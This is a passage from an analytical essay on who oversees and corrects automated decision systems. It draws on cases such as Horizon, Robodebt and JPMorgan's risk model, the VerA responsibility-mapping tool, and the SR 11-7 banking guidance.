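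Knowing how a model works doesn't always help people find its errors. Green cites research in which making an algorithm more transparent made people worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, and other experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Adensamer and colleagues describe fieldwork by Kolkman, who found that even people who work with models professionally struggle to understand them. These results suggest that an office can't make its investigators good overseers just by giving them the documentation. They don't show that a builder's knowledge is useless, because reading an explanation is different from having made the design choices.

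Builders may also be too willing to accept their own system's outputs. The closest experimental evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who studied algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it would help them. In that study, according to Adensamer and colleagues, people became more willing to use an algorithm if they could influence its output, even when their choices were very limited. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that people will even knowingly sacrifice some accuracy for this control.

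A builder has much more control than someone who can only adjust an output slightly. If that small amount of control makes people more accepting of a system, building the whole system could plausibly make them more accepting still, including when it is wrong. An analyst who decided that a 10 percent difference in income should raise the score has already thought about the claimants this rule would flag by mistake. When she reviews one of their cases, she may see an expected error of a sensible rule, while an investigator would see a reason to question the rule.

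This goes well beyond what Dietvorst and colleagues tested, which was whether people are willing to use an algorithm, not whether they notice its errors. Choosing a small adjustment is very different from spending six months on a model. Their result therefore doesn't establish that helping to build a model raises trust beyond what its accuracy justifies. Greater acceptance can also be good. Adensamer and colleagues note that people who see an automated system make mistakes lose trust in it faster than they would in another person. An investigator might give up on a useful score after three bad files, while its builder would know that all three had the same cause and that the rest of the list was sound.

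None of this evidence directly compares builders with non-builders as overseers of the same system. The Allegheny workers had not built their tool, and the West Point experiment compared two groups that both received advice from an AI system they had not built. Green's review covers whether people can oversee algorithms in general, and does not separate those who built them from those who didn't.

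A proper comparison would need to separate builders' knowledge of the system from their attachment to it. Researchers could randomly assign caseworkers to help build a score, to study how it works, or to receive only the usual instructions. All three groups would then review the same files, some with deliberately wrong scores. If those who studied the score caught more errors than those who received only the usual instructions, this would show that knowledge helps. If they also caught more than those who helped build it, attachment would likely explain the difference. The researchers would also have to count how often each group overruled correct scores, since someone who rejects every score will catch every error.

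The benefits office could try a small version of this on closed cases, where it already knows the outcome and a wrong decision won't affect a claimant. But it has only a few analysts, and they already differ from the investigators in training and experience. The results would therefore be more useful for deciding who should check this score than for settling whether builders generally make better overseers.

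## How reports of errors reach the builder, or fail to

An investigator who closes a wrongly flagged file helps one claimant, but the address rule will still flag the next frequent mover. The rule changes only if someone who can edit the program hears that it is wrong, believes it and fixes it. An investigator who wrote the program can change the rule once she is convinced it is wrong, but if someone else wrote it, her observation has to pass through other people, who may misunderstand it, forget it or decide it isn't worth sending on.

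### The path of a report

In the benefits office, a report would go through seven steps.

| Step | What should happen | How it typically breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An investigator or claimant sees that the score is wrong about a claim | She takes it for a one-off |
| Record | She writes down the claim number and what looks wrong | The form has no field for it, so she closes the file and moves on |
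| Pass on | Her manager sends the note to the analysts | The manager settles the single case and keeps the note |
| Reproduce | An analyst reruns the claim and gets the same score | Someone has updated the claim since, and the score comes out differently |
| Accept | The analysts agree that the system is at fault | They blame the user, or reply that the rule works as designed |
| Fix | They change the rule, test it and release it | The repair waits behind other work, or causes a new fault |
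| Correct past decisions | The office finds everyone the error affected and puts things right | It helps only the people who complained |

The last step, finding the people the error already affected, is easy to forget because the program works by then. Fixing the address rule in June doesn't help the people the office has investigated since January, and most of them won't have complained, because nobody told them why the office picked their claims. To find them, the office needs the old scores and a record of which version of the program produced each one.

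If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, a report has only a 21 percent chance of getting through all seven. A lasting fault produces many reports, and if each succeeded or failed independently, ten would give a 90 percent chance that at least one got through. But their outcomes are often linked, as when a manager who believes the score is reliable dismisses the tenth report for the same reason as the first.

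A recurring fault is also easier to notice when someone sees the reports together. If a fault affects five of the 500 files each month and five investigators share the files at random, then in about 70 percent of months none of them will see it more than twice. A shared log would show all five cases.

### JPMorgan's risk model

Reports of errors reach the builder most directly when the same unit builds and uses a system, but people in the unit still have to accept them. One example is the 2012 "London Whale" affair at JPMorgan, which the press named after a trader in the bank's Chief Investment Office. The office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. It had a new model, made for its own use, that calculated value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period, excluding the very worst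 outcomes. Managers used the figure to check whether the traders were taking more risk than the bank allowed, though the model didn't decide individual cases.

The model ran on spreadsheets. Staff had to copy and paste data between them by hand, according to the bank's internal report, as quoted in a blog post by Henrico Dolfing (2024). Michael Cavanagh, who led the bank's review, blamed "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes that made the risk figure too low, according to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investment site's summary of the investigation, says the new model halved the calculated risk overnight. In a hypothetical example, a unit with a limit of $100 million and a reported risk of $120 million would have to sell some of its holdings. If a new model halves the reported risk to $60 million, the unit can buy more instead.

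People inside the bank had reason to doubt the figure. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that an internal group reviewed the model and found the spreadsheet calculations "error prone". The bank never upgraded its systems to automate them. According to Insider Monkey, another risk model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, but a key risk manager in the unit dismissed that number as "garbage". The SEC, the US securities regulator, puts the eventual losses at nearly $6 billion.

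The warnings therefore failed because the people who had to accept them did not. CFO reports that some risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the unit, that its risk committee seldom met, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. The group that checked the traders' valuations also belonged to the unit. The SEC says the bank did not detect and report its full first-quarter losses partly because that group was ineffective.

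Managers stopped the trading in March 2012, but the losses kept growing for months while the bank tried to reduce the portfolio's risk. Dolfing writes that by the autumn of 2013 the bank had also agreed to pay $1.02 billion in penalties.

This failure happened in a unit that both built and used the model, but it is better evidence for an independent evaluator than for separating builders from users. If another department had built the model, the traders would still have preferred the lower figure, and the risk managers would still have worked for the unit they were checking. The unit did waste the main advantage of combining the roles, since the people who used the figure could have questioned its builders about the calculation the same day.

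### Robodebt

The Australian government both designed and ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover benefits from people who had supposedly understated their income. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared that average with the income the person had declared each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly declares that she earned nothing in those fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. She therefore appears to have failed to declare A$13,000 while on benefits, and the program calculates a debt.

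The result resembles the income error in the benefits score, but here the designers intended the comparison, so the error was in the specification. An official who reran the calculation after a complaint would have got the same debt and could have taken this as confirmation that it was correct. Reproducing such a result is of little use unless someone also compares it with evidence from outside the system, such as payslips.

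Staff also played little part in passing reports of errors to the builder. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* describes a scheme with little or no human oversight. Without a caseworker to notice that a debt looked odd, the person who received the demand had to find the mistake and convince someone of it. Even a successful complaint might have changed nothing for others, because an official can cancel one debt without questioning the averaging that produced it.

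A lawsuit could challenge the method itself. Victims brought a class action in 2019, and the scheme ended that year after a court ruled it illegal. The government settled the case in 2020. According to TRT World, the settlement covered more than A$720 million in unlawfully claimed debts and A$400 million in unlawful demands. It also included A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people, or about A$280 each.

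A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found evidence that this settlement had not taken into account, and the victims went back to court. In June 2026, seven years after the scheme ended, a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The commission also found that Robodebt had caused at least three known suicides.

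The government both built and ran the scheme, but this did not make it easy to correct. The people with the best evidence against the averaging were outside the government, so they had the same difficulty getting errors corrected as customers of any other builder's system.

### Horizon

The most detailed record of how error reports get lost between two organisations comes from Horizon, the accounting system in British Post Office branches. Fujitsu built it, and the Post Office installed it between 1999 and early 2002. Postmasters, who ran branches under contract, used it every day, as did their staff. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often made the postmaster pay, and it prosecuted hundreds of people. A postmaster who reported an error was therefore also disputing an accusation against herself.

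The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found in the first volume of its report that some Fujitsu employees knew before the roll-out that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system. The Post Office still maintained for years that the data was always accurate, and courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on that data.

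In 2019 a judge ruled on the system's reliability in a lawsuit by about 555 claimants. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries, a few of which had no effect on branch accounts. The court's technical appendix gives the history of each entry, and three of them show different ways that reports failed.

#### A year lost, then three days

At the end of 2010, Horizon failed to delete some temporary records and reused them when the same accounting period came round a year later. As a result, fourteen branches had wrong balances. One showed a loss of £9,799.88 and another a gain of £3,100.

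The two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office. According to a note by Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins, quoted by the High Court (2019), the Post Office could see the problem in its own system and wrote off the amounts, but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The error came back the following year, and this time a branch's report reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013. Fujitsu had found the cause by 28 February, and all branches had the repair by 29 October.

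The builder diagnosed the problem within three days of getting the report. The year before that was lost because the Post Office treated the discrepancies as two sums to write off. Writing them off was fair to the two branches, but it left no unpaid loss that might have made someone look for a cause.

Jenkins had an interest in showing that the delay arose elsewhere. The judge called the note somewhat disingenuous for implying that others were to blame, since postmasters could not choose whether their reports went to the Post Office or to Fujitsu. The trial did not examine communication between the two companies in much detail. But the dates suggest how much time an organisation can lose by settling a complaint without passing it on.

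#### Corrections that hid the cause

Some postmasters also ran a part-time branch, for instance in a van or a village hall. When they transferred cash to it, a screen sometimes failed to close, and each further press of "enter" recorded the transfer again. In Dalmellington in 2015, a transfer of £8,000 was recorded as £32,000.

Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases since 2010. In 108 of them, the Post Office had corrected the accounts or the postmaster had reversed the extra entry. Yet the High Court found that neither company had known this was a bug until late 2015. Fujitsu's specialist support team received one call about it that year and none in the previous five years, although more than 90 of the incidents happened then.

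If each of those incidents had independently had a 5 percent chance of prompting a call to the specialists, the chance of no calls at all would have been about 1 percent. More likely, a common cause prevented nearly all of the calls. The Post Office's barrister suggested what it was by pointing out that an outsider could not tell whether the screen or a careless postmaster had caused a duplicate. Anyone who assumed carelessness could correct the entry and consider the matter closed.

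Correcting errors one at a time doesn't have to hide the fault behind them. Every pouch of cash had its own identification number, and Fujitsu found the cases by searching for numbers that appeared twice. Someone could presumably have run that search years earlier if the Post Office had counted its corrections by type and asked why this type kept recurring.

#### A fault the builder knew about

A third bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, arose in software that Fujitsu had bought from another company, Escher. It could make a cash transfer between two tills in a branch appear twice. In February 2006 a Fujitsu support specialist wrote that the problem had "been around for years", that it affected a number of sites most weeks, and that Escher had finally done something about it. The judge concluded that its effects lasted from 2000 to 2010, although the Post Office maintained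 that they ended in 2006.

In this case the builder had information about the fault that the users lacked. The judge found no sign that anyone had told postmasters about it. In *Callendar Sq (FAD 160868)*, an email from Royal Mail's legal department, Talbot (2006) passes on Fujitsu's explanation that the helpdesk would usually begin by suggesting user error. If the problem continued, Fujitsu could recognise it by the traces it left.

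Most people who ring a helpdesk probably have made a mistake, so suggesting this is a reasonable way to handle most calls. But a postmaster who doesn't know that Horizon can duplicate a transfer may accept the suggestion, search her own paperwork for the missing money, and not ring again. If Fujitsu had sent branches a list of known faults and their symptoms, she could have told the helpdesk which fault she suspected. The list would also have given her some evidence if the Post Office demanded the money.

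Knowledge of the fault was scattered even among the people who supported the system. According to a later internal note published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022), staff usually watched for bursts of error messages and recommended that the affected branch restart its machine, which would restart overnight anyway. The note's author had summarised the bug for a court case in 2010, but admitted not having realised its full scope until writing the note. The author answered "None" when asked for evidence of later work to bring the information together.

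#### Why reports were not believed

Other detailed reports reached the Post Office without result. A judgment reproduced in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation* describes a postmaster, Mrs Stubbs, who rang the helpline many times about her shortfalls and kept her own paper records to work out what had caused them. The judge found her careful and honest. The Post Office asserted that she had to pay, and the documents it produced did not show that it had investigated.

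If the Post Office checked such a report against data from the same faulty process, the data would match Horizon's balance and the postmaster would seem to be wrong. Horizon also had an audit database, a separate record of activity at the branches, but the two sides in the lawsuit disagreed about when the Post Office should consult it. The Post Office argued that its ordinary management data was enough, but the judge concluded that this data would have been wrong in the case of the reused records.

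But better record keeping would not have been enough. The inquiry is satisfied that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce false losses. By then the Post Office had relied on Horizon data in court, so admitting a fault would have cast doubt on its own prosecutions. The inquiry will address the evidence about who knew what in a later volume. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that the police will set out their timetable after the inquiry publishes its final report.

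Horizon was also difficult to repair. A 2009 Post Office presentation described it as wrapped in "barbed wire", which made every change slow and costly. Fujitsu and its partners issued 19,842 notes about software changes over the system's life, and one entry on the court's list consists of faults introduced by earlier repairs.

Correcting past decisions has taken the longest. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, an average of roughly £120,000 each, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. People with Horizon convictions can still apply until July 2027, nearly 28 years after the roll-out began. Money can't repair all of the damage, which may include 13 suicides that families attribute to Horizon. The inquiry considers the connection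 a real possibility but could not establish the cause of each death.

### Who talks to whom

Reports of errors in Horizon had to pass from a branch to the Post Office, then to Fujitsu, and sometimes on to Escher. Arkansas divided the work on its home-care algorithm among a designer, a software contractor and the state's own assessors, and only litigation exposed errors in the code. An assessor who thinks a disabled person has been given too little care can't tell whether the designer intended this or the contractor made a mistake. The contractor can compare the code with the design but doesn't meet the person, and the designer may never see the code. A lawsuit can force all of them to explain their part to the same judge, but it is slow and expensive.

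Ordinary projects have similar gaps. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people who worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, ten of them in social security. They asked the interviewees who did what at each stage of a project, then labelled every mention of a role, task, stage or difficulty.

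The interviewees talked a lot about building and testing their systems but very little about what happened afterwards. They mentioned evaluation 90 times and monitoring 10 times. One developer said "we don't monitor what the municipalities are doing with the results", and had trouble getting a clear answer about how the municipality would use them. An adviser on a system that flagged possible fraud was unsure whether inspectors fully understood why it had put certain cases on their list, and inspectors who don't understand this will struggle to explain what the system got wrong.

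Sometimes only the managers on a project team dealt directly with people other than developers. A user's report would then have to go through a manager, who might not be able to judge it. One manager relied on the technical team's judgement about error rates and bias, and called when a model is good enough "a bit of a grey area". Another sometimes found the analysis of bias too complex to understand, despite having a technical background.

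Because of this reliance, a report can come back to the person who made it without anyone having examined the problem. Suppose an investigator tells her manager that the address rule is unfair to tenants on short leases. The manager can't assess this, so he asks the analysts, who answer that the score has passed its tests. They may be sincere, since the tests only check whether the program matches the specification. The manager passes their answer on to the investigator, who concludes that complaining is pointless.

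Dankloff and colleagues found that the citizens affected were structurally absent from the projects, from the first plans to daily use. If claimants have no way to report errors, the office depends on its investigators to notice them, and investigators see only the claimants the system has selected.

Eleven interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The counts are also rough, because a complaint that users were missing from a stage still counted as a mention of users. More importantly, Dankloff and colleagues interviewed developers, managers and advisers, but not citizens or the officials who used the systems. Some of those officials may have reported errors that the interviewees never heard about, or complained to each other and worked around the system.

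### What the failures can't prove

These cases suggest that oversight tends to fail differently when one organization both builds and uses a system than when the roles are separate. At JPMorgan, the warnings were close to the people who could act on them, but those who should have pressed the issue lacked the independence to do so. With Horizon, users had strong reasons to press their complaints, but the Post Office stood between them and the builder, and either didn't pass on their reports or didn't believe them. Robodebt had some of both problems, because the government was judging its own method and the people who could see the error were outside government.

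Fujitsu's staff knew about some of Horizon's faults without being told by postmasters, so a better route for reports would not have been enough. The Post Office also needed someone with the authority to say that its data was unreliable. JPMorgan's unit lacked such a person too.

A handful of failures can't show which arrangement fails more often, because nobody has counted how many organisations use each one. Suppose there have been two disasters at organisations that combine the roles of builder and user, and two at organisations that separate them. If 200 organisations combine the roles and 2,000 separate them, the failure rates are 1 percent and 0.1 percent. If 2,000 combine them and 200 separate them, the rates are reversed. A list of scandals also leaves out every system whose users reported a fault and had it repaired within days.

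Famous failures are not a representative sample. They are large, they harmed people who eventually found lawyers or journalists, and someone was able to prove what went wrong. An investigator's private script could misrank claims for ten years without leading to an inquiry, because nobody else knows it exists. Public scandals may therefore understate the risk of having the same person build and use a system in a small office.

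Comparing cases within one system gives better evidence that passing reports on helps than comparing a British accounting system with an American bank. With Horizon's reused records, the software and the two companies were the same in both years. The first year's reports stopped at the Post Office and the fault remained, while the second year's reached Fujitsu, which found the cause in three days. Other things could have differed, such as how well the branches described the problem.

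An office can collect this kind of evidence about itself. The benefits office could record when an investigator first reports a fault, when the analysts hear of it, and when they repair it. It could also have an investigator report a harmless fault that the analysts' manager has planted in a test copy of the score, and count the days until an analyst calls her back.

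## Who answers for an error when the work is divided

Suppose an investigator reports the address rule and gets no reply. The analysts think the head of investigations should deal with it because the program applies the rule correctly, while the head of investigations thinks the analysts should because they wrote it. Both views are reasonable, and the rule stays in the program. If the investigator had built the score herself, she would know that changing the rule was her job.

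### Responsibility and accountability

The office has to settle who must repair the rule and who must answer for it if nobody does. Adensamer and colleagues adopt definitions in which responsibility is an obligation to perform a task satisfactorily, and accountability is liability for ensuring that someone does. A manager can usually delegate responsibility, but not accountability that comes from the law or from her position. The head of the office can tell an analyst to repair the address rule, but if the analyst forgets, the head still has to explain to the city council why the office kept investigating people because they had moved house.

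Accountability also requires somebody to answer to. Cobbe and colleagues use a model by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which a person accounts for her conduct to a forum, such as a court or an auditor, that can impose consequences.

Accountability matters for catching errors as well as for deciding who answers for them. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and were less prone to automation bias. They also cite a laboratory study suggesting that people can shift blame for a bad outcome more easily when they delegate the task to a machine than when they delegate it to another person.

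### Duties without training, power or an owner

Adensamer and colleagues describe three problems that can arise when an organisation introduces an automated system. One is that staff get duties they haven't been trained for, such as judging the system's score as well as the claim.

Staff may also be responsible for results they have no power to change. If the score discriminates against tenants on short leases, an investigator who must use it can't remove the address rule, yet claimants will complain about her decisions.

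The third problem is a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody has been made responsible for some task or consequence of the system. The more people and organisations share the work, the easier it is for each to assume that another is responsible.

Hospitals provide some evidence of such vacuums. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, and legal and other experts. Nearly all knew that a model's performance can decline as patients, equipment or medical practice change, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for dealing with this. One interviewee described a laboratory system that gave wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense.

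Some of this neglect may be deliberate. Owens and colleagues point out that institutions are not always liable for harms they claim never to have known about, which gives them a reason not to look. The researchers found some of their interviewees through personal contacts, and all the interviewees did some academic research, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

A builder and a user can share responsibility for a task without having decided who does it. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewees generally wanted suppliers and hospitals to share responsibility for monitoring, and one objected to letting suppliers "mark their own homework". That objection is a good reason to involve the hospital, but someone still has to decide which of them checks the results each month. Clinicians in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical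 Decision-Making in Jordan* thought responsibility remained when AI entered their work, but found it harder to tell where it lay among the clinician, the hospital, the developer and the regulator.

### Can responsibility exceed the power to decide?

Where duties and powers don't match, Adensamer and colleagues argue that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making". This seems right for individual employees. An investigator who can't edit the address rule shouldn't be blamed for its existence. But she can still close a file that the rule has wrongly flagged and report the rule, so she keeps some responsibility for doing both.

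An organisation shouldn't be able to use the principle to excuse itself. Suppose the city buys its score under a contract that forbids any changes. Nobody on the staff can then correct the score, and the principle protects them from unfair blame for its errors. But whoever signed the contract chose to give up the power to correct it, and can be held accountable for that choice.

Formal power is also of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, consider AI agents that write software changes faster than people can understand them. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to understand a change and has five hours a day for reviews, so she can properly review ten changes a day. If the agents produce 50, she has six minutes for each and will probably approve whatever has passed the automated tests. Her name goes on all 50 approvals,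 and nobody can tell from the log which changes she understood.

Romanchuk and Bondar also use the term "responsibility vacuum", but for a case where the office has given the analyst the task and nobody has both the authority to approve the changes and the capacity to understand them. They argue that more automated tests could make this worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the test results instead of the code.

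Romanchuk and Bondar make a conceptual argument without data. They claim that beyond some volume, real review stops altogether, which seems too strong. The analyst could read the ten riskiest changes and leave the other 40 to the tests. But the office would then have to decide who answers for those 40. Romanchuk and Bondar see three options: slow the agents down, make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or the whole system, or let the software release changes itself and treat the results as the organisation's liability.

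A team that both builds and uses its score could face the same overload, so responsibility can become unclear even when the roles aren't separated. People have scope to decide only if they have enough time and understanding, as well as permission.

### Designers who decide cases they never see

The power to decide can also move from users to builders without anyone planning it. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) trace this shift in the Dutch government's handling of student grants and traffic fines.

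Officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education. Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s, they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

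Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990, a prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the offence, a computer issued the fine, and the law no longer allowed that reduction.

Bovens and Zouridis welcome the loss of arbitrary power, but argue that discretion moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who had to define vague terms and turn the law into steps a computer could follow. In the student grants system, an administrative court later rejected their reading of the rules on travel expenses, which had been applied to every student the rule covered.

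Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge that their account applies best to large agencies that process routine cases under detailed legal rules. In the benefits office, an investigator still decides whether each claim she reviews is wrong, but the people who chose the address rule decided, through the score, which 9,500 claims she never sees. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later applied the idea to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions, which is roughly how the benefits office uses its score.

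Separating builders from users leaves the investigator in charge of the individual claim and the analysts in charge of much of the selection. The office needs to hold each group accountable for its part. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that agencies publish their decision trees, and that parliament or an audit office review how designers have translated the law. Courts can also correct designers, as the travel expenses case shows, but only after someone challenges a decision.

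### Users who take the blame

When a system fails in public, people often blame its operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but adds that the control room misled them and that managers had ignored a filter's problems for weeks.

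The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

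Operators don't always take the blame for an error. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, after technicians typed in commands quickly. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already shown that the manufacturer was at fault, and the technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned. Operators seem more likely to be blamed right after a dramatic accident, when they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

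Elish also studies public perceptions, mostly American ones, rather than legal liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable who had rejected an AI system's advice. That suggests users can sometimes avoid blame by following such advice. An investigator who expects similar treatment has a reason to follow a score she doubts, which would make her a worse check on it.

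If the analyst who works through the files had also built the system, some of this blame would be fairer, because she could have changed the rule that misled her. But she would also have more reason to keep quiet about a fault, since it might be her own. A user who didn't build the system can defend herself by showing that it was wrong, as many postmasters tried to do with Horizon.

### Mapping responsibilities with VerA

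VerA is an online tool that is meant to expose these gaps and mismatches before they cause harm. Its name combines the German words for responsibility and algorithms. Users answer five blocks of questions:

1. **People:** the individuals and groups involved with the system. These names, plus "nobody", are the possible answers in later blocks.
2. **Tasks:** who has each of the seven tasks, from deciding on adoption to evaluation.
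3. **Responsibility:** who must solve the problem and bear the consequences if the system misses its targets, fits badly into the organisation, prompts data protection complaints, suffers a security breach or is used incorrectly.
4. **Authority:** who may stop the system, change how the organisation uses it, correct its data or introduce security measures.
5. **Communication:** which people and groups have channels for talking and complaining to each other.

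VerA then compares the answers and lists possible problems under six headings. The benefits office can go through VerA twice, once with the roles combined and once with them separated.

In the joined version, the unit of six builds the score, fits it into its own work and uses it. The head of the office decides on adoption, IT operations handles security, a records team manages the data, and the city's auditors evaluate the score. The unit must deal with missed targets, a poor fit and incorrect use, and it may stop or change its use of the score. The records team answers for data protection complaints and IT operations for security breaches, and both have the powers they need. Each group has a way to complain to the others.

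In the separated version, the office has split the unit in a hurry, so the analysts build the score in one department and the investigators use it in another. Each department assumes the other will fit the score into the investigators' work and answer for missed targets. The head tells the investigators to fix any problems with fitting the score into their work, but keeps the power to change how they use it. Nobody sets up a way for investigators to complain to the analysts. The other answers stay the same.

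| Warning | What triggers it | Joined roles | Separated roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassigned task | "Nobody" has a task | None | Nobody fits the score into the investigators' work |
| Evaluator not independent | The evaluator has another task | None | None |
| Responsibility without the task | Someone answers for an area that isn't her task | None | Investigators answer for a poor fit, but fitting the score in isn't their task |
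| Unassigned responsibility | "Nobody" answers for a problem | None | Nobody answers for missed targets |
| Responsibility without authority | Someone answers for a problem but can't make the necessary change | None | Investigators answer for a poor fit, but only the head may change how they use the score |
| Missing channel | Groups that need to communicate have no way to do so | None | Investigators can't complain to the analysts |

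The office could resolve all of these warnings without rejoining the work by appointing an implementer with the power to make changes, deciding who answers for the targets and giving investigators a contact among the analysts. But separation does leave it more to arrange, because the six groups in the separated version form 15 pairs that might need a channel, compared with 10 pairs among the five groups in the joined version.

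If analysts rather than auditors evaluated the office's score, the warning about independence would appear in both versions, because it depends on whether the evaluator has other tasks, not on whether the builder is also a user. None of the warnings that Adensamer and colleagues describe covers a builder who is also a user, which is unsurprising because they assume that developers don't use the system in their daily work. The lack of warnings for the joined unit therefore isn't evidence that joining the roles is safe, and an office that simply counted warnings would be biased towards joining them.

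VerA has other gaps. Its questions about authority cover how the organisation uses a system but not who may change the program, so they might not reveal that the investigators cannot edit the address rule. The five blocks also do not cover whether people have the training or time for their duties. And a group counts as an answer, so "the unit" can be listed as responsible for missed targets even if each of its six members thinks a colleague is dealing with them.

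In Adensamer and colleagues' example of the fictional recruitment agency, the tool shows that nobody handles data protection complaints and that two owners share responsibility for the targets, which may or may not be a problem. They note that the tool can't show how the agency's working group fits into the existing lines of responsibility.

### Little evidence that mapping works

Without the planned case studies, VerA's developers discussed the tool with researchers in fields such as business studies and sociology, and with representatives of Austrian employers and workers. Such discussions can show whether the tool's questions make sense, but not whether an office that answers them corrects its errors sooner. St. Pölten UAS, the Austrian university where one of the developers works, announced in *Responsible Use of Algorithms* that companies' feedback would guide further development. No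 later test of the tool appears to have been published.

The closest recent work comes from healthcare. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, centres its framework for governing hospital AI on clearly defined roles, but reports that such frameworks are not widely established. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another 2026 review, found that monitoring required an owner and a route for escalating problems, and was more useful when linked to a way of correcting the system. That supports asking about authority and communication as well as tasks, although neither review tests a questionnaire like VerA.

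An office could test its map of responsibilities by choosing a few past errors and asking staff separately who should have repaired each one. If they name different people, the map is wrong or staff haven't read it. The office can also compare their answers with its records of who acted. Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping such records at every stage of automated decision-making, and warn that organisations often leave out the human side because they don't realise it will matter.

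A map or a record will not help much if managers don't want to know about the errors. Someone outside the organisation may have to require them to name a responsible person and check that she has the power to act.

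## What laws and supervisors require

US bank supervisors have made demands of this kind for decades. In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models, which help a bank decide who gets a loan. Like most later rules, in banking and elsewhere, the US guidance mainly concerns who may evaluate a system. It does not prevent the builder from using the system.

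### Effective challenge

The best-known text is the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. The agencies thought this required incentives, competence and influence. An analyst who reviews her own manager's model may have the skill to find its faults but little reason to mention them. An outside consultant may report the faults but lack the influence to make the bank fix them. Much the same happened to JPMorgan's internal reviewers in 2012.

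SR 11-7 called for validation, which checks that a model performs as expected, to generally be done by people who weren't responsible for developing or using the model and had no stake in the result. It didn't separate developers from users, and it encouraged contact between them because users know the business and can make developers justify their assumptions.

The agencies also explained why a bank shouldn't rely on users alone to challenge a model. Users may not bother if the model hardly affects their results or if they expect a change to be expensive. They focus on the parts that affect their own performance figures or pay, and they seldom complain about an error that helps them.

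Repairing only the errors that users report can make a model worse, even when every report is correct. Suppose a credit score wrongly refuses 100 good customers and wrongly accepts 100 bad ones. If the lending staff earn commission on each loan, they will report the refusals. If the developers then repair only those errors, the score will err almost entirely towards lending too much. An evaluator who earned no commission would look for both kinds of error.

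SR 11-7 allowed developers and users to do some of the validation work themselves, provided an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. The agencies wrote that independence was "not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes. They also wanted banks to analyse overrides, the cases where staff reject or alter a model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, are often a sign that the model needs revision. In Allegheny County, analysing the call workers' individual disagreements with the score together might have provided evidence of a fault.

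### The 2026 rewrite

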